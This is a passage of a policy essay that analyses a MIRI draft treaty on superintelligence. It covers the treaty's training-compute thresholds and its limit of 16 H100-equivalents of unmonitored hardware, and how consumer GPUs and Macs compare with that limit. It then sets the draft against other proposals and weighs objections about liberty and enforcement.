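MIRI's researchers conclude that limiting hardware is not enough. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues includes a research ban for this reason. Barnett would aim the restrictions at work that makes AI more capable in general, and suggests regular interviews with the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier. That approach would fail if AI could do the research without them.

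Barnett's estimate of a few months seems too short for a freeze that also stopped large experiments. It relies on estimates of 3- to 60-fold progress a year, which come from a period when companies had more hardware every year and better models to learn from. If progress slowed to around 2-fold a year, small machines would take much longer to replace large ones. Research restrictions would then mainly guard against a rare discovery like the Transformer.

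That is also the kind of discovery they would be least likely to prevent. Frontier researchers at large companies are easy to identify, but anyone with a gaming card can try out a new design. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results that he calls the subject a waste of time. A ban could still partly work by stopping companies from funding such research and journals from publishing it. But to cover the experiments themselves, it would have to apply to short programs people run on their own computers, and most of those programs look no different from a student's homework.

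## How much unmonitored hardware a draft treaty on superintelligence would allow

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025 combines a research ban with restrictions on hardware. Anyone could keep AI chips without monitoring, as long as their combined computing speed did not exceed that of 16 H100s and their combined memory did not exceed 1,280 GB. A collection of RTX 5090s would reach the memory limit at 40 cards and the speed limit at 75, so almost every home user would stay well below both. But better training methods would let the same hardware produce more capable models every year. If governments lowered the limits to compensate, they would eventually reach ordinary gaming PCs.

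### Limits on training runs

The agreement would start with the United States and China, and would limit the computation that goes into a single training run:

| Computation in one run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer shows the code and data to an international body, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
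| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

Home users would rarely come near even the lowest limit, 10^22 FLOP. One RTX 5090 would need almost four years to do that much computation. Retraining all the weights of Qwen3.8-27B would take about 62 billion tokens of text to reach the limit, while someone fine-tuning a model at home might use a few thousand conversations. The volunteer projects INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B would have needed approval, because each used more than 10^22 FLOP.

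Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what developers used for leading open models in 2025. They wanted a safety margin because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The lower limit on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public. Governments couldn't stop people from running those models, but they might stop anyone from making large improvements to them. The drafters chose to start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists would not cross that threshold by accident and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless.

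### Why sixteen H100s

Inspectors can't count the operations on a computer they never see. The draft therefore also limits the speed of unmonitored hardware, so that a banned training run would take too long to be practical. A group of AI chips above the limit is a "covered chip cluster", which its owner must declare and keep in a facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 H100s would take at half their rated speed, using 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit:

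- 16 × 1,979 trillion FLOP/s × 50% = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- 10^22 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s = 7.3 days
- 10^24 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s = 2 years

The same 16 chips would reach the 10^23 limit on further training in 73 days. The hardware limit therefore does much less to prevent large changes to existing models than to prevent the training of large new ones.

One of the drafters' two main reasons for not setting the limit lower was to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues add that nobody would cross the limit by having a few old game consoles at home. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the thresholds as designed to exclude most household and personal use.

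The other reason was that small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find data centers with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their timetable has governments monitoring the largest sites on the first day, clusters of more than 100 H100-equivalents by day 100, and the rest within two years, except for single H100s, which it lists as "Never".

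### The limit in gaming cards and Macs

The table shows how many machines of each type would exceed the limits. The figures for Macs apply if all of their unified memory counts toward the limits.

| Machine | Number that exceeds the speed limit | Number that exceeds the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 76 | 41 |
| RTX 5070, 12 GB | about 260 | 107 |
| M5 Ultra Mac Studio, 256 GB | about 130 | 6 |
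| M5 Ultra Mac Studio, 512 GB | about 130 | 3 |
| MacBook Air (M2), 16 GB | about 4,400 | 81 |

All of these machines reach the memory limit first, because they have more memory for their speed than an H100 does. The difference is greatest for the Macs. Three Mac Studios with 512 GB each would have 1,536 GB of memory but only about a third of the speed of one H100. At 40% of their rated speed, they would need more than two years to do 10^22 FLOP and about 220 years to do 10^24. Forty RTX 5090s are just within the memory limit and are much more useful for training. At the same 40%, they would do 10^22 FLOP in five weeks and 10^24 in nine and a half years.

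The Mac cluster in Geerling's test had 1.5 terabytes of memory, which already exceeds the memory limit. Four Macs with 256 GB each, enough to run Meta's Muse Spark Open, would stay below the limit with 1,024 GB in total.

The memory limit is meant to make it harder to train a large model across several small clusters. At 16 bytes per weight, 1,280 GB is enough to train a model with 80 billion weights. The limit barely restricts people who only run models. At 4 bits per weight, the same memory could hold a model with more than 2 trillion weights, which is larger than any of the open models discussed so far. Scher and colleagues accept this because they don't consider existing models dangerous enough to restrict.

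If a developer released the weights of a dangerous model, the allowance would be much too high. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would then have to control inference too.

### What the definitions leave open

The draft does not define "accelerator memory". On an H100, the term clearly means the 80 GB attached to the chip, but it is unclear whether a Mac's unified memory, which the main processor shares, also counts. It is also unclear how firmly the drafters meant to include memory, since the definition in Article II includes it but Article V and an appendix restate the limit in terms of computing capacity alone. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who helped write the draft, mentions a memory limit as one possible response to better decentralized training. Without a memory limit, a covered cluster would require about 130 Mac Studios instead of three.

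The wording about location is very broad. Chips form a cluster if they are "physically co-located", and one of the draft's examples is three H100 servers in the same building. The definition doesn't mention ownership or require the chips to be connected. Read literally, it would cover a shop with 41 boxed RTX 5090s in stock, or an office where 81 people use 16 GB MacBook Airs. The drafters surely didn't intend this, since their commentary describes clusters as sets of interconnected chips.

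Chips in different places also count as one cluster if the total bandwidth between their machines is above 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same task. The second test would cover volunteer training networks, however slow their connections. People might still secretly combine several groups of machines that are each within the limit.

The draft treaty defines "AI chips" as chips designed mainly for AI and lists GPUs among them, but a note leaves the exact wording to a future annex. According to the commentary on Article II, any chips that can train or run AI should count once a group of them exceeds the limit. That reading has to include gaming cards, because otherwise someone could fill a warehouse with them without being monitored.

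Other articles would make little sense if gaming cards counted as AI chips. Article VI would require every new AI chip to be tracked until it is installed in a monitored facility, so nobody could buy a new gaming card for use at home. Article V requires 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, even within a country, so a person would have to give notice before selling a used card to a neighbor. The commentary on Article VI is aimed at data-center hardware, because it suggests recognizing AI chips partly by their high-bandwidth memory, which current gaming cards don't have. The agreement therefore needs a broad definition of AI chips for clusters and a narrower one for production and sales.

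Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Negotiators could fix most of these gaps, but they would have to decide whether to count shared memory. Counting it would affect a few wealthy Mac owners who pose little risk as trainers of new models, while leaving it out would exempt a type of machine whose computing speed is rising quickly.

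### Other proposed limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a limit half as high in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they propose making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They concede that "something would be lost", but argue that setting the limit too low would hamper a few people's projects, while setting it too high could kill everyone. Nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so this limit would not affect many households either. The argument depends on their view that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely would give more weight to the lost projects.

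Anthony Aguirre's limits are much higher. His *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) called for hard limits on both the total computation used to train a model and the speed at which it runs. *Keep the Future Human*, the later version of the essay, would let an international agency compensate for better algorithms, presumably by lowering the limits.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, lists the figures in these and other proposals, including *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025). The last column below shows how long hardware at the speed limit, running at its full 16-bit speed, would take to reach the compute threshold at which training is banned.

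| Proposal | Training banned above | Speed allowed without a license or monitoring | About how many RTX 5090s | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | – | 8 H100s | 38 | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | 75 | 2 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | 480 | 320 years |
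| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | 4,800 | 32 years |

The proposals that allow more unmonitored hardware also allow much larger training runs. A ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP doesn't need to cover a room of several hundred gaming cards, because the cards would take centuries to do that much computation. Scher and colleagues want to stop runs a thousand times smaller, so their proposal has to cover much smaller clusters.

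*Building the Pause Button* relies more on the chips themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes its main tools as chip registries, licenses that a chip can check offline, and built-in counters that stop a chip after a set amount of computation. Gaming cards already in people's homes have no such counters.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), one of the first detailed verification schemes, also focuses on specialized chips and does not cover consumer devices. The chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep records of each training run, which inspectors could use to check that the run had produced those weights. Governments would track new chips from the factory so nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

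Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs from their survey and leave it to further research whether these could be used to break an agreement. That is a large omission, because they also expect better hardware and low-bandwidth training methods to let consumer GPUs perform the same amount of computation.

### A limit that weakens every year

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, although other estimates range from about 2 to 60. If the treaty's limits stayed fixed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would eventually produce a model as capable as Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. To prevent that, governments would have to lower both the training limits and the limit on unmonitored hardware.

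| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Fixed limits: years until 10^24 FLOP is enough to match Grok 4 | Falling limits: years until the hardware limit equals one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9 | 6 |
| 3-fold | 6 | 4 |
| 10-fold | 3 | 2 |

At the drafters' own rate, a government that lowered the limits to keep pace would have to start monitoring owners of a single top gaming card after about four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and call it "certainly not morally desirable" to do so. But if governments left the limits unchanged, home hardware would become a greater threat each year. The 2-fold rate may be more realistic if large-scale training has stopped, but the same problem would still arise later.

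Even the first reduction in the limits would affect some home users. Scher and colleagues mention a possible lower limit of eight H100-equivalents. If the memory limit also halved, to 640 GB, two Mac Studios with 512 GB each would exceed it, and Meta presents two M5 Ultra Macs as the desktop setup for Muse Spark Open. The owners might have to move their machines to a monitored data center and use them remotely, which would defeat the purpose of having a private machine. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days. Keeping the lower limits after that would require the agreement of both the United States and China.

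Growth in hardware creates a similar problem between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that either of two countries might secretly break. As computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the level at which everyone stopped, so the other country has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Safety research that both countries carry out and verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism applies to the MIRI draft, which lets chip production continue unless the treaty's council caps it.

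### Restricting research early

The draft treaty would try to stop AI methods from improving, so that the computation needed for a dangerous model, and therefore the limit of 16 H100s, could stay the same. Article VIII would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on decentralized training and faster AI chips. The commentary adds that governments might also need to restrict work on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Medical AI, robotics for specific tasks and other narrow applications would remain unrestricted.

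Steady progress would give governments time to adjust the limits, but a sudden advance might not. Scher and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on steady progress. First, a single invention can reduce the computation needed as much as several years of typical progress would. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. Second, a completely different approach to AI might need far less hardware from the start.

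The restrictions would also have to start early, because nobody can take back a published method or a released model. Barnett argues that governments can't tell in advance when they will lose the ability to restrain AI, so they should act before the signs are clear. Barnett also suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead. This would keep more hardware in places that governments can monitor, but applying it to gaming cards would mean no longer selling them to gamers.

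The research ban would protect home users from one kind of intrusion but impose another by outlawing some experiments they might run on their gaming cards. Countries in the agreement also could not publish, fund or teach prohibited research.

### Objections about liberty

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main precedent for it is the US rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside the government. The courts have never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Another precedent is the US restriction on exporting encryption methods, which the government largely lifted in 1996.

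Critics have also compared chip controls to a surveillance state. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios, faced this criticism after publishing *AI 2040*, a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds that governments already regulate medicines such as Xanax similarly. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, but most people hardly notice. Under the plan, chip factories, data centers and large buyers would do the paperwork.

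Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, too many for anyone to gather secretly, so nobody would need a license for a laptop. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments could cap it with tradable permits or require manufacturers to redesign their chips so they can't train AI.

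This is a good answer for the hardware and methods of 2026, but it is less convincing for later years, because the computation needed to match a 2026 frontier model could fall. If it fell 3-fold a year, the share of the world's consumer devices needed would drop from 5–10% to about 0.1% in four years, even if nobody made any more. The plan would also require AI companies to publish their research so that many companies and countries could compete. That would help prevent one company or government from gaining too much power, but it would also give people with gaming cards the methods that the MIRI draft tries to keep from them.

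### Objections about enforcement

Governments could not interview everyone the research ban would cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. They admit that work on a different approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and "commonly available hardware", and that interviews and chip tracking would probably miss it.

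Small clusters are hard to detect too. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. One automated classifier found every larger site in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a shipping container and can be cooled by the kind of air conditioner found on 43% of US commercial buildings. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, and three Mac Studios draw less than one. For clusters this small, governments would have to rely mostly on sales records, voluntary reports, informers and undercover operations.

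Sales records would help much less with gaming cards. The commentary suggests monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Five RTX 5090s bought together would just exceed that threshold, but a person could buy the same cards one at a time from different shops. Manufacturers also ship about 12 million gaming cards every quarter, and many are later resold privately.

Chips with built-in controls to enforce the rules are years away. Ansari examined 20 possible hardware controls and found that those a treaty most needs, such as counters that track a chip's total computation, are also the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take one and a half to four years to develop and another four to become widespread. By then, if progress is 3-fold a year, the hardware limit would have fallen below one RTX 5090. Owners could also keep using older cards that lack the controls.

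These weaknesses matter less while dangerous training still takes a large cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government might succeed in hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even the smallest such site would have as much computing power as 625 private clusters at the treaty's limit, with fast connections between all its chips.
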